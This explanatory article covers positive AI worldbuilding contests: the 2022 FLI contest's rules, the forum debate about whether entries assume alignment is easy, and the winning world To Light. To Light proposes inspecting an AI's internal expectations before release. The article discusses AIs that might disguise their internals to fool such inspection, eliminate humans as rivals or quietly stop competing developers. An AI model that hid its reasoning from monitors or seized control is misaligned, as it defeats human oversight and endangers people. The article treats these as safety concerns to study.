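# Positive AI worldbuilding contests and how their entries handled alignment

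## What positive AI worldbuilding is and how to judge an entry

Novelists and film studios use worldbuilding to create detailed, internally consistent settings for their stories. In positive AI worldbuilding, people instead construct a possible future of our own world in which advanced artificial intelligence exists and life has gone well, and they explain how it came about. The best-documented effort is a contest that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part and 20 worlds reached the final. Other organisations have since run similar contests and courses, and some AI safety researchers have written success stories of their own.

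Many people who study advanced AI think that it could escape human control, or that it could give a handful of people control over everyone else. Each entry therefore needs to explain why neither happened in its future, and some explain much more than others.

### Plausible worlds and probable ones

Anthony Aguirre, one of the contest's organisers, used Star Wars to explain worldbuilding in the Future of Life Institute interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Under the rules of the Star Wars world, travelling faster than light is easy and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are no cleverer than people. The world also contains things that obey the rules, such as a desert planet with its own politics. Viewers who have absorbed the rules would be surprised to see something from Star Trek. Consistency here means roughly that the rules give a reader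 grounds for objecting that some event does not belong.

Entries had to be consistent, and because they described futures of our own world, they also had to obey the laws of physics and use technology that could exist by 2045. But the Future of Life Institute told entrants in its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, that worldbuilding "is not prediction" and that a world could be plausible without being the most probable one.

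The organisers had to put it that way because a world can be believable at every step and still be very improbable as a whole, simply because it is detailed. Entrants wrote a timeline with at least two events for each year, or at least 46 events over 23 years. If each of 46 events has a 90 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9^46, or about 0.8 percent. Saying that a winning world will probably not come true is therefore a weak criticism. A better criticism identifies a single step that is hard to believe given what came before. In a world with advanced AI, the step to check first is the one where the AI turns out to be safe.

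Forecasters also write detailed futures, but they must meet a different standard. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a dated story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They conceded that it was one of many possible futures, but their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they said that the scenario was not a recommendation. Months later, they added a note for readers who had taken the title too literally, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster should make that kind of correction, but a worldbuilder doesn't have to, at least about dates.

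Several of the same people later wrote something in between, a scenario called *AI 2040*, published by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, AI Futures Project. It describes Plan A, a policy under which governments agree to slow AI down. The group recommends this policy and predicts what would follow from it, but does not expect governments to adopt it. In its launch post, the group called the result "plausible enough to aim for", which is close to what the organizers of the 2022 contest wanted from entrants.

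### Why the organisers wanted hopeful futures

The Future of Life Institute gave two main reasons. One was that it found the media's pictures of the future overwhelmingly dystopian. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has run several later projects of this kind, made the same complaint about the way people talk about AI. Its *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* lists some common reference points: *Black Mirror*, *1984*, and the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips. Neither organisation backed the complaint with a count of films or novels, though most people who have watched much science fiction would probably agree with it.

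The other reason is that people cannot steer towards a future that nobody has described, which would be true even if most films were utopian. Aguirre compared society to a parent, who can prevent some accidents by imagining them but will miss the child's opportunities by imagining nothing else. Yelizarova, his fellow organiser, thought that hopeful worlds were also harder to write, because a detailed good future has to contain answers to problems that nobody has yet solved. If she is right, the exercise tests entrants as well as encouraging them.

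The contest's organisers hoped to get usable ideas from it, as they had from an earlier exercise. In 2019 the institute held a meeting called the Augmented Intelligence Summit, at which some 40 or 50 people built a future world together. They came up with an AI assistant that had a legal duty to act only in its user's interest, similar to the duty of a doctor or lawyer. Aguirre said that two published papers grew out of this idea, and he credited the concreteness of the exercise. A writer can mention self-driving cars without working out any details, but a scene in which a character gets into one after a night's drinking requires deciding who owns the car and whether it reports on its passengers. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post on further research by a co-author of *AI 2040*, similarly argued that a policy plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through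 it concretely even once.

The safety question matters because people hope to find usable ideas in the entries. A reader can still enjoy a hopeful story whose AI is safe by luck, but a policy team that borrows the story's institutions may be copying something that had nothing to do with the happy ending.

### AGI, the alignment problem and the power problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A satellite navigation device can only find routes, while an AGI could also fill in the driver's tax return. The 2022 contest required entrants to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years by 2045.

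The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system reliably pursue what people want, and how to know that it does. A child who is told to tidy a bedroom might push everything under the bed. This makes the room look tidy from the door, which is close to what the parent asked for but not the same. A parent glancing in from the door couldn't tell the difference. The parent could find out by looking under the bed, but people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are may not know where to look.

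The power problem is the problem of who controls powerful AI. It includes arms races and the concentration of power in a few hands. More obedient AI can make this problem worse, just as tenants have more reason to worry about their landlord if the caretaker who holds the keys to every flat does exactly what the landlord says.

In the same building, solving one problem does not solve the other. Giving the tenants a vote on the caretaker's instructions ends the landlord's power, but a caretaker who misunderstands the instructions, or ignores them at night, is as dangerous as before. AI Futures Project argued that even if AI companies succeed in aligning their systems, the result will be an "unprecedented concentration of power", in which a tiny group, or one person, commands the world's only army of superintelligences, meaning AI systems smarter than humans in every way. Conversely, dozens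 of companies in many countries could each own a powerful system that does not do what its owner wants.

The two problems do affect each other. Companies or countries in a race have less time to test what they build, so a bad answer to the power problem makes the alignment problem harder. Ending an arms race gives a world more time to work on alignment but doesn't solve it.

### Four labels for an entry

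Four labels, created for this reference and not used by the contest's judges or entrants, describe how an entry deals with either problem. An invented world shows how they work. In it, an AI runs a large hospital in 2045, and the world's author has one sentence to explain why patients are safe.

| Label | What the entry offers | The sentence about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | What people did, why it worked, and how they could tell | Engineers trained the system on how patients fared a year later, so that it gained nothing by dressing up the ward's figures, and they checked by planting chances to cheat and reading its internal reasoning whenever it passed one up. |
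| Delegated | The name of a body or programme that solved the problem, but not how | The World Medical AI Agency solved the safety problem in 2034 and now certifies every hospital's system. |
| Assumed | Circumstances in which the problem is mild or absent | AI systems turned out to grow kinder as they grew more capable, and the hospital's was no exception. |
| Sidestepped | A world that does not build the dangerous AI, or keeps it out of use | The hospital's AI is a bundle of narrow programs for scans, doses and rotas, because a treaty bars everyone from building a general one. |

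An explained account can still be wrong. A sceptical doctor could object that a year is too short a time to measure, or that a clever enough system would learn to keep its cheating out of any reasoning the engineers can read. These are good objections, and only the first of the four sentences is detailed enough for a reader to raise them. A reader can ask little about the World Medical AI Agency except what it did. For the sentence about kindness, the question is how likely such luck would be. For the treaty, the question is how to enforce it, since somebody has to stop a hospital in a country that never signed, and that is a matter of power more than of engineering.

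An entry can get different labels for alignment and for power. The engineers in the first row explain reasonably well why the machine serves its patients' health, but they don't address who decides which patients it admits. If the owners tell it to admit the richest first, a well-aligned system may do so.

The labels describe what an author wrote down, and the contest required each answer, including the one on how AGI had stayed safe, to be under 250 words. A team that gave a delegated answer may have had a mechanism in mind but used its words on something else. Still, a reader who hopes to learn how a good future could come about can only use what the team wrote.

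### Background conditions and easy mode

A background condition is a fact that people in the story cannot choose. The two that matter most are how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves when nobody holds it back. An action is something people in the story do. In the hospital world, the treaty is an action and the growing kindness of AI systems is a background condition.

A story can assume that AI progress slows down, or it can explain how people slow it. The rules of *GPU World*, a 2026 story contest about a future with one powerful AI chip per person, stipulate that frontier progress stops on 1 September 2026, so AI gets cheaper and faster but never becomes superhuman. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it for ten years. Both stories give humanity a long reprieve, but only the agreement in *AI 2040* is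 something a government could try to copy.

Easy mode means reaching a good outcome by assuming favourable background conditions instead of through what people do. The phrase comes from the comments under the contest's announcement, where readers argued over whether the contest would reward it. Relying on a very difficult action is not easy mode, since people can still attempt it. Any author writing about the future also has to decide how some things turn out, so an entry can assume some favourable conditions, and the test is how much of its good ending depends on them.

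An entry labeled "assumed" is in easy mode by definition, at least for the problem it assumes away. Entries with other labels can still be in easy mode. The engineers at the invented hospital needed at least a year to see how their patients fared, so their careful method works only if AI improves slowly enough to allow that. *AI 2040* also depends on having enough time. An interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the delay as a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Governments in the story choose the delay, but they can't control whether a decade is long enough for this work.

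Sometimes the organisers set the condition themselves. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, from a Foresight Institute programme, starts by telling students that AI in 2035 is still a tool under human direction. It later asks them which part of their world "might be too easy".

### The projects in order of date

- January to June 2022: the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from a research centre whose joint team won a second prize, appeared on 30 June.
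- 2023: Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a podcast on the eight top winners. Its introduction places the contest in the previous year, although the institute's own project list, Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, dates the series to 2024–2025.
- February 2025: the Foresight Institute's worldbuilding course.
- 3 April 2025: *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a forecast and so a point of contrast.
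- August 2025: the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* and the Future of Life Institute's *Tomorrow's AI*.
- 1 May to 31 July 2026: the *Protopian Prize*, a short story contest from Metagov, a group that studies digital self-governance.
- 12 May to 30 June 2026: the AI Futures Challenge, from the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme.
- 9 July 2026: *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project.
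- August to October 2026: *GPU World*, with Neal Stephenson, Gwern Branwen and Matt Huang as judges.
- 28 September 2026: the winner of the Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for film trailers, in Google's *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026).

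## The rules of the 2022 contest and the dispute over them

The contest opened on 1 January 2022, and entrants had until 15 April to send in a world. Each world had to fit seven facts about the future, which the Future of Life Institute called ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
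- The United States, the European Union and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising fast.
- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its future looks bright.

The organisers wanted AI to be the one enormous change, so they limited how much else in the world could change. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre said this excluded scenarios such as a world government, a world broken into countless small powers, a pandemic that kills half of humanity, or a nuclear war. Yelizarova said they chose 2045 because most people now alive could expect to see it.

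### What entrants sent in

An entry had four parts. For each year, the timeline needed one figure, such as a rise in GDP, as well as the two events. The institute marked down timelines with gaps and disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. They also had to make an original piece of art, music or video, which annoyed several readers of the announcement who could write but not draw. One of them planned to prompt an online image generator repeatedly until it produced a decent picture.

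The remaining part was a set of 14 questions. Four of them bear directly on alignment and power:

- **Safety.** How had the world kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far"?
- **Distribution.** Was one AI system far more powerful than the rest, or were there a few such systems, or many of similar ability?
- **Arms races.** How had the world avoided major AI arms races and wars?
- **National power.** Who made national decisions in the United States, the European Union and China, where did they make them, and what had advanced AI changed about that?

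A fifth question covered changes in how countries govern new technologies, including AI. The other nine covered inequality, life expectancy, human rights in two countries, a problem that AI had solved, a new institution, a new technology other than AI, the transformation of one sector, and how people find fulfilment.

Entrants had up to 500 words for the question on national power and under 250 for each of the others, or about 3,750 words in all. The safety answer could take up at most a fifteenth of that total, the same share as the answer on life expectancy. Nobody has a solution to the alignment problem, so describing one in 250 words is hard. But a team could still have sketched a mechanism within the limit and said what evidence people had that it worked.

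But the institute did not ask entrants for evidence that the AI was aligned. They could answer the safety question in full without it, and any team that wrote about testing or inspection chose to do so.

### Prizes, judging and the organisers' four goals

The first prize was $20,000. There were also two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000, and the judges could award up to five extra prizes of $2,000 for anything they liked, bringing the total to $70,000. The organisers preferred teams to individuals and raised the prizes for larger teams. A team of five got double, so each member of a five-person team that won first prize would receive $8,000, compared with $20,000 for a lone winner. If teams of five had taken every prize, the total would have been $140,000, which is probably where IEEE Spectrum got the figure in *World Builders Put Happy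 Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022).

The 144 teams had 352 members in total. The judges had a month to pick 20 finalists. The public then had a month to read the finalists' worlds, vote and comment, and the judges considered this feedback when ranking the finalists. The institute had planned to name the winners on 15 June, but Will Jones (2022) announced them about two weeks late in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, after what he described as an extensive process of screening and reviewing.

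The announcement did not name the judges. It listed plausibility, appeal and consistency with the ground rules as criteria, but gave no weights for them. A prize is therefore weak evidence about the alignment part of a world, since the judges may have excused an unconvincing safety answer because the stories were good.

The institute had four goals for the contest:

1. To get people thinking about the future in more positive terms.
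2. To find ideas for its own policy work and for projects it could run or fund.
3. To meet possible collaborators from outside its usual circle, including artists and writers.
4. To improve its messaging.

The messaging goal came from the institute's worry that a vivid picture of a disaster can make people react to the possibility of it, however unlikely, and turn against the whole technology. The institute hoped to pair its warnings with something attractive but lacked the material. By June 2022 it was already backing a follow-up contest for television pilots set in a future that most people would like to live in.

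An entry can serve as messaging if it paints an attractive picture of the future, even if nobody can explain how the world got there. To be useful for policy work, it needs steps that would work outside the story, and the picture itself hardly matters. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether one set of entries could serve both purposes.

### What the organisers settled in advance

| Question | What the organisers fixed | What they left to entrants |
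|---|---|---|
| Is the AI safe? | It has caused no catastrophe by 2045 | How people kept it safe, how hard that was, and how they knew |
| How fast does AI improve? | AGI by 2040, then rapid change in a world that is still recognisable | Why change did not come faster |
| How many top AI systems are there? | Nothing | One, a few, many, or some other arrangement |
| How do the great powers get on? | Three blocs in rough balance, with no major war | How they avoided an arms race |
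| Who holds power inside a country? | The result is not a dystopia | Who decides, and whether AI changed that |

For both problems, the organisers specified the outcome and asked entrants to explain how it came about. On 21 January they added a note to the announcement saying this was deliberate. They wanted people to concentrate on how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes when AGI arrives. This seems reasonable, since a team told to assume success can devote its whole entry to explaining the method.

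Entrants had the most freedom in deciding how AGI was distributed in their worlds. IEEE Spectrum corresponded with two of the finalist teams. One had imagined a single AGI with a direct link to nearly every human brain, and the other had imagined more than 1,000 AGIs living among people as digital humans.

How fast AI improves when nobody slows it down, by contrast, is a background condition. The organisers required at least five years of AGI and a world that had not changed beyond recognition, so they had partly set that condition unless a team could explain who had slowed AI down.

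### Five years of AGI and a steady balance of power

Readers noticed this almost at once. The announcement drew 55 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people work on or worry about risks from AI. The commenter at the top of the thread expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity, meaning technological change so fast that it would make the world unrecognizable. On that view, no story could both follow the rules and be plausible. Another reader feared that stories set in such a world would teach people false assumptions. A third found it strange that entrants had to imagine AGI arriving without some surprising upheaval in who holds power.

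One defence was to use the word AGI flexibly. If a writer applied it to the AI that existed seven years before the singularity, a story set five years later would still take place two years before the singularity. Rohin Shah, another commenter, showed how this could work with a common definition of a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it counts as slow if the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two.

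An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9 percent a year. Shah supposed that growth reaches that rate halfway through the doubling and called the AI that exists at that point AGI. The slow doubling then has four years left, and the fast one takes two more. The singularity comes after both, more than six years after AGI, which leaves room for the five years in the ground rules.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a loose use of the word. Yelizarova's definition in the interview covered every task that a human can do, including AI research. A system that can do that research as well as the best people, and that its owners can copy thousands of times, would probably speed up its own development a good deal, and the economy might then grow faster than 9 percent a year.

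A commenter called Czynski replied differently in *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*, writing that even growth on Shah's schedule would cause massive disruption in world politics. This separates the objection about the pace of growth from the one about the balance of power, which is harder to answer. Suppose that two blocs start with equal economies and only one has AGI. If its economy grows at 9 percent a year for eight years and the other's grows at 2 percent, it ends up about 1.7 times as large. A balance of power might survive that, but an entrant would have to explain how. For example, all three blocs might get AGI at about the same time, or the leader might share it.

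Aguirre, answering for the organisers, wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", according to *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, the forum's page of his posts. He conceded that the scenario was conservative about AGI's power to transform the world. He said that he and his colleagues had kept the rest of the world much as it was in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that this was the most likely future. He also denied that a rapid takeoff was certain. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus, a site he co-founded, gave about a 20 percent chance to a takeoff of more than 60 months.

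The one-in-five estimate supports both sides. That chance is high enough for a contest that never claimed to predict anything. But on the organisers' own evidence, the rules limited every entrant to slow futures that had a one-in-five chance of happening, and most people who might learn from the entries would not know this.

In the February interview, Aguirre said that there was some tension between the power of AGI and a world that had not changed very much, and that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. Some welcomed the job, including one commenter who announced an entry in which general agency would emerge abruptly and be very hard to align. The commenter said that explaining the five quiet years had turned out to be almost trivial.

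### Kokotajlo's warning about easy mode

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised the objection that matters most for anyone hoping to use the entries. He accepted asking for a good future, or for one that appeals to ordinary people, but worried that whether the future goes well depends partly on three things people can't do much about: how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, and how likely the world is to get warning shots, meaning smaller AI disasters or near misses that alert people before it is too late. Writers who must provide a happy ending will be tempted to set all three favourably. Their stories would then be too optimistic about things readers can't control, and people who tried to bring about those futures would fail.

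He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020, asking for stories in which the coming Covid pandemic kills few people and barely hurts the economy. Writers would make the virus less infectious and less deadly than it really was, masks and vaccines more effective, and the public more obedient to lockdowns. A government that planned from those stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus, because a mild one had been enough in the stories.

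The analogy is good because it shows how the damage happens. A real government can order the lockdown described in the Covid stories, but it fails in reality because the author adjusted its strength to a virus that doesn't exist. Similarly, a reader might copy an AI inspection agency from one of the contest's worlds and find that it worked there only because AI systems in that world were easy to inspect.

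The comparison is also a little unfair to writers in January 2020, who could not have known how infectious the virus was. Similarly, nobody in 2022 knew how hard alignment was, and experts disagreed widely, so a writer who made it fairly easy was not ignoring a known fact. Kokotajlo's complaint still holds, because it concerns the whole set of stories. If experts' guesses range from easy to nearly impossible and almost all the entries treat alignment as easy, the entries together give a false picture even though each one is defensible.

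He proposed telling contestants about the problem and asking them to start from a realistic future, then describe actions that would steer it somewhere good. They could propose very difficult actions, but relying on wishful thinking would be cheating.

Aguirre agreed, writing that the interesting cases were those in which things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck". Any good future would probably owe something to luck, he added, but that part was less useful to study. He said the organisers would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. Kokotajlo then made the firmer proposal that they announce that realism about the things nobody can change is an important part of the judging, and harshly mark down entries that seem to assume easy conditions. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who later tried to learn from the entries.

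The ground rules did not change. The note of 21 January included an instruction to focus on how the world avoids catastrophe, which is at least a push towards agency, but no warning about easy mode or penalty for it. An entrant who read only the announcement, and not the comments, would have had no reason to think that an entry might lose points for making alignment easy.

### The charge of propaganda

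Czynski wanted the institute to drop the approach altogether. Czynski believed that any future that met the ground rules was false, and that presenting a false future as a hope was lying. Czynski thought the institute would at best mislead the public, and at worst its staff would come to believe the stories and set their priorities by them.

Part of this argument came from "Eutopia Is Scary", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky thought a future much better than the present would also alarm people today, just as modern life would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin. Czynski concluded that a vision made to look familiar must be wrong, and urged entrants to break at least the three rules about world politics.

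Jackson Wagner, a reader with no connection to the institute, replied that the contest was about 2045, not humanity's final state. He argued that if people did solve alignment, they would probably ask their AGI to bring in changes slowly enough for everyone to adjust. He also thought that people who believe in a strange but wonderful future should give an honest approximation of it in familiar terms, rather than keep quiet about it, invent a pleasant future they don't expect (which he called "pure propaganda"), or describe it so frighteningly that everyone rejects it. Czynski replied that the second of these alternatives described the contest exactly.

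Kokotajlo seconded this, but asked whether the contest didn't fall into that category if the organisers' constraints were unrealistic. He said he would have supported it enthusiastically without them. He then suggested a scenario that met the rules and that he found believable. In it, an aligned AGI already has very advanced technology and hands it out gradually because people have asked it to. The United States, the European Union and China have no real power of their own, but the AGI leaves many decisions to them because people still want them to matter.

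Wagner thought this was exactly what the institute wanted from entrants. He also offered other readings, including one in which AI stops improving at about human level, and one in which the world is sliding towards disaster in 2050 but the timeline ends too soon to show it. The second would follow the rules to the letter, but he expected judges to mark it down for being so bleak. If the chance of any good outcome from AGI were 30 percent, he saw nothing wrong with writing about that 30 percent. But he thought a story with a 0.001 percent chance might mislead people about the odds, unless its author was sincerely looking for the most workable route to a difficult goal.

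Kokotajlo apparently wrote the next reply, which said that the two of them now basically agreed. Aguirre endorsed most of what Wagner had written and said that the contest was only the first step in a larger programme, which would try other sets of constraints. Czynski remained unconvinced and objected that a cautious first AGI would leave a second developer free to build another and use it recklessly. Robert Kralisch answered that a true AGI should be able to stop competitors quietly.

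"Propaganda" is too strong a word for a contest whose organisers published their assumptions and said they were not making predictions. But the exchange exposed a weakness in the rule about the balance of power. In both Kokotajlo's and Kralisch's versions, the three blocs remain in place because an AI far more powerful than any of them allows it or stops others from interfering. This satisfies the wording of the rule but does not preserve the balance it describes. Whoever instructs the AI has the power that the blocs appear to have, so an entrant who took this route would still need to address the power problem from scratch.

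Wagner also saw a risk that the most plausible route to a good 2045 might be one the institute would not want to publish. He gave the example of a few people at an AI company who secretly run the world through their AGI. If entrants suspected that judges would dislike such a story, they would write about governments cooperating for the good of all, even if they thought that less likely.

### What the finalists turned out to be gloomy about

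Wagner later entered the contest and became a finalist. He wrote in the thread that his own entry was on easy mode, mostly because it made new institutions such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events, seem effortless to introduce. He thought such reforms were achievable but a long shot and would need many people to work hard for them, and he hoped the story would encourage some to do so. This is the milder fault under Kokotajlo's distinction, since reforms are actions.

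He had expected the other entrants to write unrealistic utopias and was surprised by how dark many of the stories were. Their authors worried about giant corporations and the climate crisis, but mostly not about alignment. Many seemed unaware that alignment was a difficult and frightening problem, so their worlds were too optimistic about it by default.

This was one competitor's impression, and he gave no count. He also warmly recommended several rival worlds in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, including one by a seven-person team with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk. The darkness itself broke no rule, since Yelizarova had told IEEE Spectrum that the institute was not trying to push utopia and only wanted futures that were not dystopian.

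If Wagner was right, though, Kokotajlo had predicted the result but not quite the reason. He expected people to assume alignment would be easy because they needed a happy ending, but many of the entrants Wagner described don't seem to have known that alignment was a problem. They could write gloomily about corporations and the climate, so they were not too hopeful in general. Most likely, they had heard much more about those dangers than about misaligned AI. Harsher marking would have done little for a team that did not know what it was getting wrong, but Kokotajlo's other suggestion, to explain the problem to contestants first, might have helped quite a lot.

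### AGI by 2040, seen from late 2026

The ground rules required AGI by 2040 at the latest. As of December 2026, that deadline looks cautious. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments delay it. Kokotajlo has expected AGI early for years, and in an undated comment on the forum he gave even odds of it within about four years. The date is still uncertain, but a sceptic would now object to other parts of the rules first.

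An earlier arrival of AGI strengthens the original objection. The rules asked for at least five years of AGI before 2045, and Shah's slow takeoff allowed a little more than six years between AGI and the singularity. If AGI arrives in 2040, his schedule puts the singularity in 2046 or later, after the stories end. If AGI arrives in 2030, the same schedule allows a singularity as early as 2036, nine years before the day the stories describe. A writer who assumed AGI in 2030 would need either a much slower takeoff or people who deliberately hold AI back for most of a decade.

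The Future of Life Institute has become more alarmed. Its newsletter of 1 August 2026, headed "The most urgent warning shot yet", listed a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for the option of a slowdown. Kokotajlo thought writers would be too hopeful about warning shots, among other things, but some do seem to be occurring. Aguirre has since written a study, *Control Inversion*, which the institute says explains why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them.

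Entrants in 2022 could give their characters up to 18 years to reform governments, negotiate treaties and set up inspection bodies before AGI appeared. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and wants to use one of those plans now has less than four years.

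## To Light: reading an AI's expectations before releasing it

Mako Yass, a programmer and philosophy graduate from Auckland, won first prize on his own with a world called To Light. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said he entered because people kept arguing that nobody could meet the contest's requirements. He thought their argument was flawed.

By 2045 in this world, an AI has designed Brightmoss, a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. A second technology, tempering, moves a person's mind into a tougher and more flexible form, roughly what people now call mind uploading. Some of the tempered live in huge structures around the sun. The biggest remaining problem is that a few people refuse the medicine and die. Wagner recommended the entry to readers who might not want to read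 a UN report.

Yass assumed difficult background conditions, in which AI systems at some point start, quite abruptly, to set their own strategies, and people get the first such system wrong and have no second try. He gave his reasons in *Appendix to a Safe Path* (2022), a long post published while the public was reviewing the finalists. An AI might pick up crude goals early in training and keep them, much as a child taught never to cross a road without an adult, because "stay safe" is too hard to apply, might still refuse to cross alone as a grown man. By the time the AI can understand what its trainers want, it can score well whatever its goals are, so the scores no longer correct them.

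### Asking an AI what it expects

Yass called his method Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or demoncatting. Before anyone releases a powerful AI, researchers find out what it expects the world to look like afterwards. They find where the AI stores its knowledge and enter the question there, in the form the AI uses to question itself. Yass hoped it would then answer as truthfully as it answers itself, whereas in conversation it could lie.

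The researchers first have to decode how the system represents what it knows. Yass gave a toy example in which they find symbols linked by relations: A is B, C is B, and A is D C. This could mean that the sky is blue, the ocean is blue and the sky is above the ocean, or that lemons are yellow, bananas are yellow and lemons are sourer than bananas. Each further relation rules out some readings, and he expected only one to remain in a network with millions of relations. The researchers would start with mathematical theories and simple facts that any capable system must know, and use these to decode the rest.

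He saw two difficulties with this step. Searching for a small pattern inside an enormous network is a hard computing problem. The search also requires the system's knowledge to be in a format people can understand, and he did not know how safe that assumption was. Nobody is close to decoding the human brain, but researchers can copy, pause and search a computer, which they cannot do to a brain.

Once they can read the format, the researchers find the process the system uses to query its own knowledge, insert their questions about the future, and take any alarming answers to world leaders. Yass wanted people to build and automate the tools in advance, so that a laboratory could get a frightening answer almost as soon as it had its first AGI. This would shorten the dangerous period when AGI exists and nobody can align it, but only by reducing the time people would otherwise spend arguing about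 whether there is a danger.

The podcast's host asked what would make researchers look for bad news about their own system. Yass answered that researchers don't want to die either, but conceded that this motive does not always influence an organisation's decisions. He suggested vast public funding for alignment programmes inside every AI research organisation.

### How many humans are left

One of Yass's sample queries counts people. He expected the parts of an AI closest to its language to be the likeliest to deceive, so the query avoids the word "human" and describes one physically. A "probable human" is any place that contains calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton, along with certain ratios of other chemicals. The researchers ask for two numbers:

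1. How many probable humans does the AI expect, on average, in the solar system today?
2. How many does it expect 1,000 years from now, if it gets unmonitored write access to the internet tomorrow?

The researchers can use the first number to check the definition, because it should be about eight billion, but they have no such check on the second number. Yass's wording would probably fail the check, because human bone is mostly calcium phosphate, not calcium carbonate, which is the main material of seashells. A system that applied the definition literally might answer that there are hardly any humans now, and the researchers would notice and fix the chemistry.

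Suppose they fix it, and the AI answers eight billion for today and three for the year 3045. Yass regarded such an answer as essentially a confession. He argued that an AI that does not care about people has a reason to remove them, since they might build a rival to it. Even if something else killed them, the AI would be expecting a catastrophe it had declined to prevent.

A predicted collapse could still be a false alarm, because people might choose to have fewer children or to change into a form that no longer matches the definition. Something like this happens in To Light, where tempering lets people become whatever they wish. If researchers put the query to a perfectly aligned AI just before that future, it might well predict a collapse in the number of skeletons. Yass chose "cataclysmic" over "catastrophic" because none of his queries could distinguish a wonderful upheaval from a terrible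 one, and he worried that leaders who learned to forbid every upheaval would condemn humanity to permanent stasis.

The query can also give false reassurance. It only counts people, so an AI that expected to keep ten billion people in cages would pass. The average can also mislead. Suppose an AI thinks its release has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of leading to a population of 200 billion. Its average estimate is 20 billion, more than twice today's population, which would reassure a researcher who saw only that number. Yass's plainer version of the query avoids this second problem by asking whether the population shrinks suddenly, and by a lot, at any point in the next thousand years, and this AI would have to answer that it probably does.

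### What Yass added in the appendix

Yass wrote in the appendix that demoncatting is not a reliable test for alignment. He had accidentally implied in his entry that it was, and was glad he could still edit the entry.

He also doubted that the method would work on an AI that expects people to inspect it, because it would have a reason to make whatever they read look harmless. This had worried him before the deadline, but he put it aside to finish, hoping that some systems would not think of it. Afterwards he was unsure whether that hope was reasonable, and he wrote that he did not know how to prevent the problem. One of his rough ideas was to inspect a system early, when it already has readable expectations but has not yet worked out that anyone might be looking.

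So To Light does need one favourable condition, which is that at least one dangerous AI reveals its danger. Yass's defence was that the method only has to work some of the time. This is a good defence, because a method that is poor at showing that an AI is safe can still be quite good at raising an alarm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the query gets an alarming answer from 30 percent of dangerous AIs and 5 percent of safe ones. An alarming answer then raises the chance that the AI is dangerous from 50 percent to about 86 percent, while a reassuring answer lowers it only to about 42 percent.

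Repeating the test makes detection more likely. If five laboratories each test a dangerous AI, and each test has a 30 percent chance of producing an alarming answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. This assumes the results are independent. If all five systems expect inspection, they may all look harmless, and the later tests will add little to the first.

Yass's answer on how to detect danger counts as explained. He describes what researchers do, why the answers might be truthful and which answers should frighten people, in enough detail for a chemist to find a mistake. The label doesn't cover how to show that an AI is safe, which he didn't claim to explain.

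### From a frightening answer to an alliance

In Yass's story, AI developers first coordinate among themselves through a body called the Human Alignment Taskforce. Governments then join, and the effort becomes the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). Every advanced AI research institution must belong to it, and all the major powers take part. It has campuses in Taiwan and New Zealand.

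Yass thought abstract arguments about a future danger would never produce cooperation on this scale. A demonstration might, because it is evidence about a machine that already exists. A president who hears that an AI in a laboratory expects him to be dead by the end of the year has a personal reason to stop the race.

He might not believe such a result, since few politicians could check it and a government behind in the race would have an obvious motive to fake one. Yass had a reasonably good answer to this in DemonKitt, an open-source set of demoncatting tools. A suspicious government could run the queries on its own AI instead of trusting anyone else's.

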